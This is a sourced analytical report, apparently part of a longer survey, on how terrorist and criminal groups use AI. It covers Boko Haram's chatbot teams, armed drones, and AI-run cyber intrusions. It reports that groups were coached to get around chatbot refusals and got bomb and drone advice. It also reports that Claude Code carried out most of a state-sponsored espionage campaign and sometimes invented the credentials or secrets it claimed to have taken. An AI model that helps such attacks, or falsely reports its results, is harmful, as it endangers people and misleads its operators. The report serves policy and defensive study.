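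ISD counted 50 people killed in the United States in 2025, an increase of 316%, which implies about 12 the year before. A few unusually deadly attacks can produce such a jump by themselves, so it isn't good evidence that the rise in AI use led to more deaths. A fair test would compare attackers who used AI with otherwise similar attackers who didn't, to see whether the first group succeeded more often or did more harm. Researchers would need to know which attackers had not used AI, but a police file may omit any mention of a chatbot only because nobody checked.

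### Chat logs as evidence against suspects

Chat logs persist, which helps prosecutors, although it is a problem for researchers. According to DW, an expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings and forensic reports increasingly contained logs in which suspects asked for bomb-making instructions, validation of their ideology or justifications for an attack. Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai, and the prosecution then used his messages to Sarai in court.

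The psychiatrists relied on the same messages but disagreed about Chail's state of mind, which affected his sentence. One saw signs in his correspondence that he was losing contact with reality. Another found very little evidence of psychosis in the chat, and pointed out that Chail had wondered whether the chatbot loved him only because of its programming.

Chatbot logs can also be evidence against someone who never used the chatbot. In the Palm Springs case, the complaint against Park, the alleged supplier, included AI records from Bartkus, the dead bomber. The records helped establish what Bartkus was researching just before Park arrived.

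Chail told the chatbot on 5 December that he was an assassin, and on 17 December, eight days before the attack, he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. A human reading these messages could have alerted the police in time. British Columbia's planned lawsuit concerns a similar missed opportunity, OpenAI's failure to report what the school attacker had written. But a company that reported every violent message would send the police too many fantasies, stories and jokes, so the reports would be useful only if the company could identify the few users who meant what they wrote.

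## Interviews with former members of Boko Haram

Court files reveal little about armed groups that ordinary police cannot reach. Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed former members of one such group, Boko Haram. Her study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published on 10 July 2026, takes its title from a former commander's remark. It is among the first field studies of how an active terrorist organisation uses AI. The interviews are fairly strong evidence that Boko Haram organised itself to use chatbots, but weaker evidence of how much it gained from them.

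Boko Haram emerged in Nigeria in the early 2000s. The conflict has since killed about 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million around Lake Chad, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement has two rival factions. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) belongs to the Islamic State's international network. The other is known as JAS, the initials of its Arabic name.

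### Who the former members were

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026 in her later article for Lawfare. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine, a publication of the US military's Africa Command. Juelich told the news agency AFP that most could describe AI use only in 2023 and 2024, and just one could speak about 2025 (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). The study therefore mainly concerns models that are now two or three years old.

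Former fighters rarely discuss this subject with outsiders. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich said she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and still needed to build a lot of trust before people would talk. Her doctoral thesis, *Turbulence and Stability* (Juelich, 2024), was about civilians who cooperate with the group. Long acquaintance probably made the interviewees more candid, but people who trust a particular researcher aren't a random sample of former members. Their accounts can show that a practice existed in some places, but not how many of the group's units followed it.

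The main claims have some support. Juelich spoke to each person about twice on average, which gave her a chance to return to earlier answers. Members of both factions described AI training and specialist teams, and rivals are unlikely to have agreed on a story. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find.

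### Training and specialist teams

Islamic State operatives began training ISWAP members to use AI in about 2023, both online and in person, according to ASIS International. Roughly 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. A former member recalled that the trainers used a projector to demonstrate the tools. The trainers supplied laptops, accounts and paid subscriptions, and gave further help afterwards. The training also covered what to do when a model refused a request. Former JAS members said they had also been trained, through different jihadist contacts.

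The claim about training has some separate support. According to Fortune (2025), members of the US House of Representatives were told at a hearing that the Islamic State and al-Qaeda had held workshops to teach supporters to use AI. That makes similar training in Nigeria more plausible, but doesn't confirm that it took place.

Each faction then set up its own AI teams of five to 20 people. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that leaders chose trusted members in senior technical and operational roles, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. The teams worked behind the front line, where they questioned the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, trained other users and managed the accounts. They used at least six services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

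Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools. They sent questions to a commander or the AI team and got answers back. Leaders restricted access to keep control, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). This also meant the group needed only a few people with an internet connection. Low internet use in a region is therefore a poor guide to whether an armed group there can use AI, especially as jihadist groups in West Africa have used Starlink, the satellite internet service.

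Boko Haram already had specialist teams. The Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African research organisation, had previously interviewed former combatants about ISWAP's use of technology. Its article *ISWAP’s use of tech could prolong Lake Chad Basin violence* describes a media team equipped with laptops, satellite phones, cameras and high-speed printers. Both factions also run their own police service, according to ISS's *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*. An organisation that runs such teams could add a small AI team without much difficulty.

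Researchers who relied on public evidence had seen almost none of this. In June 2025 GNET described terrorists' use of AI in Africa as emerging and unsophisticated, and cited reports that ISWAP used it to edit videos and written messages. The Islamic State's Afghan and Pakistani branch published its first official advice on AI that same month. If the former members are right, Islamic State operatives had by then been teaching commanders in Nigeria for about two years. The accounts also challenge the view that terrorist groups adopt new technology slowly, at least when it is as cheap to try as a chatbot.

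### What the teams used AI for

Former members said they consulted AI before, during and after operations. The table lists the main uses by category, along with other possible explanations for any improvement.

| Use | What former members described | What else could explain a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and equipment | Identifying captured equipment, fixing faults and improving explosive devices | The skills of the group's own engineers and bomb-makers, or of foreign trainers |
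| Planning | Sending smaller and better-coordinated units | Experience of heavy losses |
| Secrecy | Advice on avoiding detection | Encrypted equipment from the Islamic State |
| Decisions during an operation | Suggested changes of tactics | Commanders' own judgement |
| Review afterwards | Explanations of what had gone wrong | Discussion among the survivors |

One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 fighters into an attack and lost 60. With AI's help, it later learned that sending only 20 sometimes made sense, he said. A chatbot may well have suggested this, but losing nearly a third of the force had already given commanders a strong reason to try something else.

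The claims about weapons are more worrying. A former JAS commander said that advice from AI had made the group's bombs more powerful, and others said they had used AI to improve armed drones. Juelich told AFP that some requests, such as questions about motorcycles, are not necessarily malicious, but that safeguards should have stopped the requests about explosives and had not. Former members said that the chatbots refused some requests, but that the refusals were manageable.

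Juelich, like some analysts of the Western plots, thinks chatbots are new in that they let people ask specific questions and get step-by-step instructions. In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), Klein calls AI a "force multiplier", meaning that it improves what groups can already do rather than creating new forms of terrorism. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* interprets the study the same way. The description fits nearly every use in the table, but that doesn't mean the effect is small.

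### The motorcycles and the trench

The most detailed example concerns a military base that ISWAP failed to capture because soldiers had dug a trench in front of it. Fighters had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and asked AI how they could do the same. According to dexteringram's retelling in *The Handler Was the App*, the chatbot supplied a series of steps, and mechanics adapted the motorcycles. The riders then practised over trenches that they had dug and filled with broken glass and fire.

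Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. If those 26 were all the riders, more than two-thirds died before the attack. The survivors crossed the trench in the next assault, and the group took the base.

The chatbot helped with only part of this. The idea came from a film, and the mechanics already knew how to work on motorcycles. The chatbot's advice may have saved the group some time or persuaded its commanders that the plan was feasible, but it did not give the riders the tacit knowledge they needed. They had to learn by attempting the jump, and they suffered heavy losses doing so.

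Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", the Washington Examiner reports. The motorcycle training gives little support to that view, because the group had AI's advice and still lost 18 people to trial and error. Without the advice, more might have died, or the commanders might have given up the idea and nobody would have died in training.

Better safeguards would probably not have prevented this use, because stunt riders and film crews have good reasons to ask the same question. A developer could recognise the danger only from other questions asked from the same account, or from knowing who was asking.

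### What an organisation can do that a lone attacker cannot

A lone attacker who tried the same jump would have had one attempt, and would probably have died if the odds were anything like those in ISWAP's training. The organisation could lose 18 people, keep what it had learned and continue. Most of the chatbot users in the Western cases could not absorb failures in this way, so their experience is a weak guide to what an armed group can do with AI.

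Armed groups can also correct chatbot mistakes that an isolated novice might not notice. Boko Haram's teams included engineers and bomb-makers who could judge an answer before anyone acted on it, and fighters who could report back when an answer failed. The team could then ask a better question, and could do all this without a more capable model.

Training lets one person's discovery reach many others. A team that learns to use a chatbot well can teach commanders elsewhere, while a lone attacker's skill is usually lost when they are captured or killed. Training also makes the group less dependent on any one member. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse in Mosul as its engineers died. A group that has trained several people in its methods might recover faster from such losses, although the replacements would still lack the practical skill of those who died.

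Juelich believes that jihadist groups now share knowledge of AI through the same channels they have long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics. In her study, she also argues that similar training "has likely reached other affiliates" of the Islamic State, because the organisation spreads technical skills across its branches. That is a reasonable inference about groups close to the Islamic State, though her interviewees could only describe Nigeria. The inference is weaker for al-Qaeda, whose networks approach AI differently, as Harmouch reported in Asia Times.

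Organised use also has drawbacks for the group. A meeting of 50 leaders gives an intelligence service a chance to find them all in one place. Laptops, subscriptions and foreign contacts leave traces that a lone attacker with a free account would not. Keeping ordinary fighters away from the tools may protect the group's secrets, but they must then wait for answers, which matters most during a battle.

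### What members said about mass-casualty weapons

Some former members told Juelich that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and some expressed openness to them. Neither faction has managed to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to ADF Magazine. The interviewees described only conventional uses of AI. Juelich treats the statements about mass-casualty weapons as a warning that terrorists might seek help from AI with chemical and biological weapons.

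The warning is fair, as long as readers don't take it as evidence of a programme. "Considered" could mean anything from a serious discussion among leaders to a commander's passing remark, and a few former members cannot speak for the current leadership. The interviews do weaken the reassuring argument that groups of this kind have no interest in such weapons.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that close ties to local people can restrain a group. Boko Haram relies on civilians who cooperate with it, but these ties have not prevented it from killing and displacing enormous numbers of people in the same region. They might more reliably restrain it from using a weapon that could spread among its own supporters.

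Even a willing group would need more than information to run a laboratory. Boko Haram's AI teams suggest that the group has some organisational ability, but asking AI for advice on captured guns and motorcycles is no evidence that it could do laboratory work.

### How far to trust the accounts

According to HSToday, Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved Boko Haram's capabilities, and she does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. She also did not test whether the methods her interviewees described would work against current safeguards. ASIS International quotes a passage from the study that seems to make a stronger claim, that parallel improvements "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement could have made possible. But the passage does not isolate what AI contributed.

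The interviews' greatest weakness is the lack of a comparison that could separate AI's effect from other causes. Boko Haram received AI training from the same network that gave it equipment and other military knowledge. If its bombs became more powerful in 2024, for example, the chatbots might have been responsible, but so might a foreign instructor who arrived with the laptops, or a local bomb-maker with another year's experience. A former fighter who sincerely credits AI could therefore be mistaken.

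Recent attacks don't settle the question either. ISWAP carried out more than 200 attacks and killed at least 500 people after it began an offensive in early 2025, according to ISS's article on the factions' intelligence networks. The article emphasises spying, which generally comes before the factions' attacks, rather than AI. Most of Juelich's interviewees had left before the offensive started, so they could not have seen whether AI played a part in it.

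The interviews could overstate or understate the group's use of AI. People describing events from a year or two earlier may have forgotten whether an idea came from a chatbot or a colleague. A former commander may exaggerate his group's sophistication to seem more important. Crediting AI for a better bomb also shifts some of the blame away from the people who built it. But a commander outside the AI team may have seen only a fraction of its work.

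The 27 interviewees may not all be independent witnesses, because several may have attended the same training session or heard the same story afterwards. Agreement between the two factions is therefore more valuable, though it supports the broad claim about training and teams better than it supports any single anecdote.

Because the evidence is dated, the current risk could be lower or higher than the interviews suggest. AI companies told the *New York Times* in July 2026 that their safeguards had improved greatly since 2024, and Juelich accepts that the safeguards may have changed since her interviewees left. ASIS International calls the improvement debatable, citing more recent tests. The models have also become far more capable, so if safeguards fail today, a group could get better help than it did in 2024.

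AI companies could answer some of these questions by looking for accounts linked to the group, and armies could do so by examining captured laptops. OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the Washington Examiner by describing their rules and safeguards. In the replies it printed, neither company said whether it had found any Boko Haram accounts.

### Juelich's proposals

Juelich wants AI developers to test their safeguards against organised users who share what they learn, get coaching and keep trying after a refusal, and not only against one person asking one dangerous question. Her interviews support this proposal well, because they describe users whom single-question tests would miss. The tests would still have to include harmless-looking requests, or they would overlook cases like the motorcycles. Juelich also wants companies, governments and researchers to exchange evidence sooner.

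She asks governments to treat terrorists' use of AI as a present problem and to find out which groups have received training, how far the practice has spread and what more capable models could do for them. These questions are more for intelligence services than for AI companies. Hersman told the Washington Examiner that interviews like Juelich's were imperfect alone but could become "incredibly valuable" when combined with other information. Hersman's proposed fusion centre would also run classified tests of models.

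Strong safeguards at one company do little good if a group can switch to another company's chatbot. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," Juelich told the Examiner. Boko Haram used both American and Chinese chatbots, and *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the findings led to calls for the two countries to act together. Even joint action would do little to stop a group from running open-weight models itself.

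Safeguards may also affect individuals and organisations differently. According to ADF Magazine, Steph Guerra of RAND argues in a separate report on biological threats that cutting off information and materials may stop a person with few resources, while a well-funded group is harder to stop and may respond more to higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught. For Boko Haram, that would mean pursuing the trainers, payments and equipment as well as the accounts. Governments already know how to disrupt such networks, and they could do so without first deciding how much the chatbots had helped.

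## Drones and driverless vehicles: the record of attacks

Former members of Boko Haram said that chatbots had helped them improve armed drones. AI on board the drone could also take over some of the pilot's work. Armed groups' use of drones has grown quickly since 2016, but as far as the public record shows, human pilots have done nearly all the flying that requires judgement.

Most of these weapons are small commercial drones, the kind people buy for photography. An operator can use one to watch an enemy or drop a small explosive. The pilot of a "first-person view" (FPV) drone steers it using video from its onboard camera, and the drone explodes on impact.

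### The growth in attacks

In 2016 the Islamic State and other armed groups in Syria began to use commercial drones as weapons, not only for scouting. Al Majalla's *How AI can increase the threat of terrorism* (2023) reports at least 440 drone attacks by non-state groups worldwide between 2016 and 2020, 433 of them in the Middle East. The article names no source for the total and does not say how many of the attacks were the Islamic State's, so it is only a rough guide. Most attacks still happen in the region, and Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*, put the share in the Middle East and North Africa at more than 90%.

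Many more groups now have drones. ACLED, a non-profit organisation that records political violence around the world, counted 469 non-state groups that had used drones in attacks in the previous five years. According to ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), 58 of them did so for the first time in 2025, and such groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year. Because ACLED counted groups rather than attacks, a gang that used a drone once has the same weight as the Houthis in Yemen. The count also includes militias and criminal gangs that have no political aim.

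Mexico's drug cartels are a borderline case. They mostly fight over money and territory, but the United States designated six of them as foreign terrorist organisations in 2025. Mexico's army recorded 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first six months of 2023, according to CSIS's *Illicit Innovation*. Even the last figure may be too low, because CBS News (2023) reported that people in parts of the state of Michoacán described attacks as almost daily.

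Later figures come from other sources and do not continue the army's series. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of public information for NCITE, records 221 incidents over the five years, according to Small Wars Journal. The army had counted 600 in the first two and a half of those years. Public records probably miss many bombs that fall in remote villages and hurt nobody. The army may also have counted bombs rather than attacks, since CBS News lists the army's 260 drone cases alongside a tally of explosive devices. A graph joining the two series would show a sharp drop in drone attacks that may not have happened.

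The figures published in 2026 are less reliable. Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks since 2020, but it draws on the army, ACLED and private consultancies, whose records may overlap. It also describes all 221 NCITE incidents as lethal, although only 27 killed anyone. In July 2026 the defence secretary said that the army had found 625 explosive devices in Michoacán since the previous November, but this number includes landmines as well as drones, according to Vanguardia's *Detecta Defensa 625 narcominas y drones en Michoacán* (2026).

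Colombia has better recent data, because two bodies counted attacks there in both 2024 and 2025. The Guardian reports that ACLED's count rose from 38 to 149 and the defence ministry's from 61 to 333. The attacks also spread from 12 municipalities to 41.

In Nigeria, ISWAP started using drones later. In 2022 it released a video of army camps that it said it had filmed from drones. In December 2024 it sent four drones armed with grenades against a Nigerian base, as part of an assault that injured five soldiers, according to ADF Magazine's *ISWAP Use of Weaponized Drones Alter the Battlefield in Lake Chad Basin* (2025). By March 2026, ACLED had recorded 16 drone incidents involving the group, ten of them attacks and the rest surveillance, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026). ISWAP carried out more than 200 attacks of all kinds in the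 offensive that began in early 2025, so probably no more than about one in twenty involved drones.

Other African groups use drones more. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, was involved in more than 100 cases in three years, according to the same Guardian article. ADF Magazine gives a much lower figure for all insurgent groups in Africa. It reports nearly 60 attacks in 2025, almost three times the number in 2024. The two sources probably define an attack differently. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) finds that groups across the continent have moved from gathering intelligence with drones to attacking with them.

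Drones have killed relatively few people in some of these conflicts. The 221 incidents in Mexico killed 77 people in five years. CSIS finds that firearms kill far more people than drones in both Mexico and Colombia. ABC News' *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed* reports that the army still encountered many more roadside bombs than drone-dropped ones in 2024. Attacks that use drones can also fail. Drones played a key part in four simultaneous ISWAP attacks that killed five soldiers in October 2025, but ADF Magazine's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026) reports that the army drove the attackers back and killed 50 of them.

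The number of deaths is a poor measure of the fear these attacks cause, however. CSIS notes that some 600 people reportedly left one town in the Mexican state of Guerrero in 2023 because of constant drone attacks. A weapon that can arrive without warning may frighten people even if it usually misses.

### What AI could take over from the pilot

AI could do three parts of a drone crew's work. The table leaves out chatbots that advise the crew, because they do not fly drones.

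| Function | Human skill it replaces | Use by states in war | Use by non-state groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Steering the aircraft to the right place | Yes, for decades in some weapons | Pre-set routes, yes. No confirmed public case of AI navigation |
| Recognising a target | Finding the target and keeping the aircraft on it | Yes, usually after a person has chosen the target | No confirmed public case |
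| Coordinating several aircraft | Teamwork and timing among several pilots | Yes, in Ukraine | No confirmed public case |

Ordinary commercial drones already automate much of their navigation. They hold themselves steady and can follow a pre-set route, which is one reason novices can fly them. Following a fixed route does not require a drone to interpret its surroundings, so this kind of automation need not involve AI. Al Majalla says that armed groups sent "automated drone swarms" towards a Russian airbase in Syria, but this may mean only that several drones followed pre-set routes.

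With target recognition, software would identify the target instead of a pilot or observer. Both sides in Ukraine have fielded drones that can keep following a target once an operator has selected it. Software that can tell people apart would be more useful to a terrorist who wants to kill a particular politician than to one who wants to frighten a city and may not care who gets hurt.

Drone coordination has advanced furthest in Ukraine, where by 2025 Ukrainian units had AI systems that let one operator pick a target and leave a group of drones to organise the strike among themselves. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* calls this the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat, though it cites a researcher who thought the technology fell short of a full swarm. It also says that nobody has yet observed swarms in operational use choosing and attacking targets without any human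 input.

An organisation with enough pilots can get a similar effect without AI. In March 2024, the cartel La Nueva Familia Michoacana carried out 15 drone attacks within 72 hours, using more than 20 explosive devices. Coordination software would make a bigger difference to a lone attacker, who can otherwise fly only one drone at a time. The attack counts are weak evidence about lone attackers, because they come mostly from places where organised groups fight openly and can practise.

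The lack of confirmed AI cases is only moderately reassuring. Attack records usually don't include what software a drone was running. Some camera drones can automatically follow a moving subject, so a group could have used this simple form of AI without anyone noticing. A group that relied on advanced AI in many attacks would be harder to miss, because investigators recover wreckage and groups like to publish videos of their successes.

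### How drone skills spread

Armed groups can get drones most easily on the commercial market, and most adapt products that anyone can buy. CSIS puts the Chinese company DJI's share of the world market at about 70%. In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) attribute the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar, where many resistance groups build their own, to commercial components, freely available knowledge and informal networks in which groups share what they have learned.

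ISWAP seems to have gone from looting drones to making them. ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones* (2026) describes a report by the Institute for Security Studies, based on interviews with insurgent informants and intelligence sources. The institute found that the group now makes drones in its own workshops and has its own specialist operators. It considers this especially significant because no foreign state sponsors the group.

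ISWAP may still have had help from individual foreigners. Mohammed (2026) reports in *Military links failed ISWAP attack in Borno to foreign terrorist facilitators* that the Nigerian military has named a Palestinian it believes to be the group's overall trainer. The claim comes from one side in the war and does not establish that he taught anyone to build or fly drones.

Terrorist groups also get drone technology from states and their allies. Iran backs the Houthis, who are working with al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's Somali branch to develop drones, according to ADF Magazine. Groups also learn from captured equipment. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies by Terrorist Organizations* (Siboni and Tsipsis, 2025) says that Hezbollah has taken apart captured drones to study their components.

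The role of sponsors is easily overstated. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in December 2024. According to the same reporting, this aid played only a modest role. The group had been making its own drones since 2019.

Fighters can also bring skills home from a war. In July 2025, Defense News reported that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating whether people with cartel links had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones. The investigation followed a warning from Mexico's intelligence service, according to KEDT (2026). If the suspicion is correct, it could help explain more advanced cartel tactics in future, but not the steep rise in Mexican attacks between 2020 and 2023, which came before the reported infiltration. CSIS dates the first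 apparently confirmed use of an FPV drone by a cartel to April 2025, and that drone failed in its mission.

In all these cases, people passed on equipment and human skill. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* finds no sign yet that AI capabilities have moved from war zones to terrorists by the same routes. It argues that battlefield training makes an attempted attack more likely to succeed but is unlikely to make more people want to attack.

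Several reasons probably explain why terrorists have used AI less than drones. Cheap drones with human pilots already do what most groups want. Military AI systems are newer and scarcer than drones, and armies have good reason to guard them. An experienced pilot, however, can take their skills anywhere and train others with shop-bought equipment.

This pattern may not last. Training each new pilot takes time, but software can be copied almost for free. If a drone maker or a careless army released or leaked good targeting or coordination software, it could reach many groups much faster than human skill ever has. Siboni and Tsipsis treat swarms and AI-enabled targeting as a growing risk rather than something terrorists already have, and the evidence supports that view.

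### Driverless vehicles

In the usual scenario, a terrorist loads a car with explosives and sends it to its target with nobody inside, or uses a driverless car to run people over. AI would remove the need for a driver, who might be killed, be arrested or back out at the last minute. One person could also send several vehicles at once. AI would not give the attacker a rare skill, since most adults can already drive.

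Accounts of past attempts often confuse remote control with autonomy. A remotely controlled vehicle has a human driver who is somewhere else. A partly automated car handles some of the steering and braking but needs a person to supervise it. Only a driverless vehicle would make the journey without a person driving or supervising it.

Al Majalla says that armed groups have deployed remote-controlled vehicles and that the Islamic State experimented with "semi-autonomous" ones, but again names no source. *Emerging Technologies and Terrorism* (Sim, Hartunian and Milas, 2024), a book from a NATO counterterrorism centre and the US Army War College, states in its executive summary that terrorists have practised attacks with "automated vehicles". The summary gives no group, place or date, and "automated" could mean anything from a radio-controlled car to a driverless one.

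No terrorist attack with a self-driving vehicle appears to have been publicly confirmed, though the UN's 2021 report included the scenario. Much the same was true of drones before 2016, but they became cheap products that a buyer could fly without involving anyone else. Driverless cars are still expensive. In most services that offer them, a company owns the cars, knows who booked each ride, films the inside and can stop a car remotely.

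Attackers who use vehicles today also have little reason to wait for driverless ones. The Islamic State found people willing to die driving its bombs, and lone attackers who ram crowds often expect to die or be caught. Driverless vehicles would be most useful to a group that has explosives but few willing drivers, or to a person who wants to get away. They could become more attractive to attackers if private owners could buy fully driverless cars and send them out empty. Manufacturers would then have to decide which uses to block.

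### Defences and controls on sales

Armies can detect drones with radar and stop some of them by jamming them or shooting them down. These systems can protect a base or a stadium but not a large rural area. CSIS argues that covering rural Mexico or Colombia with jammers would cost too much, interfere with air travel and cut off local people's communications. Police forces are less prepared than armies. Distributing the equipment more widely would also make it more likely that cartels would get some of it. A cartel member has already been photographed carrying a jammer worth about $100,000.

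Governments have nevertheless begun to spend heavily on countering drones. *Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Policies and Efforts*, from Florida International University, reports that Colombia is planning a $1.7 billion "anti-drone shield" and that Mexico has introduced prison sentences of up to 53 years for criminal drone use. Mexico also keeps 165 anti-drone units on its northern border, according to Cuiriz (2026) in *México despliega 165 equipos antidrones en la frontera norte*. Yet most of the attacks NCITE recorded took place much further south, especially in Michoacán and Guerrero, though some have since reached the border.

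Several of these defences interfere with an operator's control of the aircraft or help police find the operator. They would be less useful if AI left the operator with less to do. Defenders can also use AI to spot small aircraft and tell them from birds, so it is unclear which side would gain more.

CSIS would rather target the supply of drones than the people who fly them, because the cartels have no factories of their own. NCITE's researchers take a similar view. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026), a summary of their webinar, says that shooting drones down is not enough because cartels treat them as commodities, and that the researchers want to identify the markets, transport networks and experts the cartels depend on. CSIS acknowledges that investigators know much less about where the drones come from than about smuggled guns.

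Controls on finished drones will do less against groups that build their own, as ISWAP and the Myanmar resistance do. Governments would have to control motors, batteries and circuit boards, which hobbyists, farmers and repair shops also buy. Taiwo Adebayo of the Institute for Security Studies wants Nigeria to block the insurgents' supplies and disrupt their financing, DW reports. That might slow a workshop that needs a steady flow of parts, but would do little to stop a lone attacker who needs only one drone.

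## Computer networks and infrastructure: what AI-run intrusions show

A cyberattack needs no motors, batteries or explosives, so controls on physical goods can't stop one. AI is also better suited to cyberattacks than to most forms of violence, because nearly all of the work happens on computers. AI agents have done most of the work in several break-ins by states and criminals. There is no public evidence that a terrorist group has used AI agents this way.

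### Stages of an attack, and an AI agent that did most of them

Attackers usually begin by choosing a target and studying its computer systems. They find a weakness that lets them in, then widen their access until they reach the systems or data they want. Once there, they may copy data, demand a ransom or damage the systems. Each stage used to need people with some training, and failure at any stage could end the attack.

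Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack in which an AI agent did most of these jobs. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

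| Stage | Who did the work |
|---|---|
| Choosing the targets | People |
| Building the system that ran the attacks | People |
| Studying each organisation's computers | Claude, which reported back to the operators |
| Getting in | Claude, which looked for weaknesses and tested them |
| Widening access | Claude, with little supervision |
| Copying and sorting data | Claude, with little supervision |

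Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could match. Claude's safeguards failed to prevent the attacks. In the ten days after detecting them, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

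The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much of the campaign's success was due to Claude. People chose the targets and built the system that let Claude work with so little supervision. A group without those skills could not have run this campaign just by opening an account.

Claude also sometimes produced login details that did not exist, or presented public information as secrets it had extracted. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A professional spy would probably catch these errors, but a novice might waste days on them or claim a theft that never happened.

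### Later cases

By September 2026, criminals and individuals were working in much the same way as the spies of 2025, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI agents carried out or directed the technical work, and people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

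One group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected its malicious software, AI agents began rewriting it. In one criminal case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, used one stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

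A politically motivated hacker with stolen access to AI services also kept up a campaign against several victims. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. Of these attackers, the hacker most resembles a lone terrorist. Anthropic's list of those responsible includes states, criminals, spyware sellers and politically motivated individuals, but no terrorist organisations.

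That is only modest evidence that terrorists aren't trying. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and it chose notable or new cases, so it might have left out a terrorist's clumsy, failed attempt. The cases may also understate what AI can do, because none of the cyber operations involved the company's most capable models.

In a larger sample, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that technical skill no longer separated low-risk from high-risk users. High-risk users instead stood out for "orchestration", the ability to get AI to carry out a long chain of steps. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* adds that attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages than before. The sample covers only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to assess, so it may overrepresent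 ambitious attackers. Orchestration also takes skill, but this is becoming less of an obstacle because people can now download ready-made systems that do much of it.

### A simulated attack on a company

Controlled tests can show how often AI agents fail, whereas case reports cannot, because failed attacks attract less attention. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

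Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American closed models averaged 28.5. GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for cyberattacks in June, reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. The institutes also tested the models on 41 real flaws in software that powers Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, but the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

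The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so a member of the public would get less help from those models than their scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so its lower score may be a better guide to the help an ordinary attacker could get.

The simulated company was an easy target, though. The models started with access to the network, and the designers had built in a route to the end. Nobody was defending the network, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone gives it initial access and tells it to.

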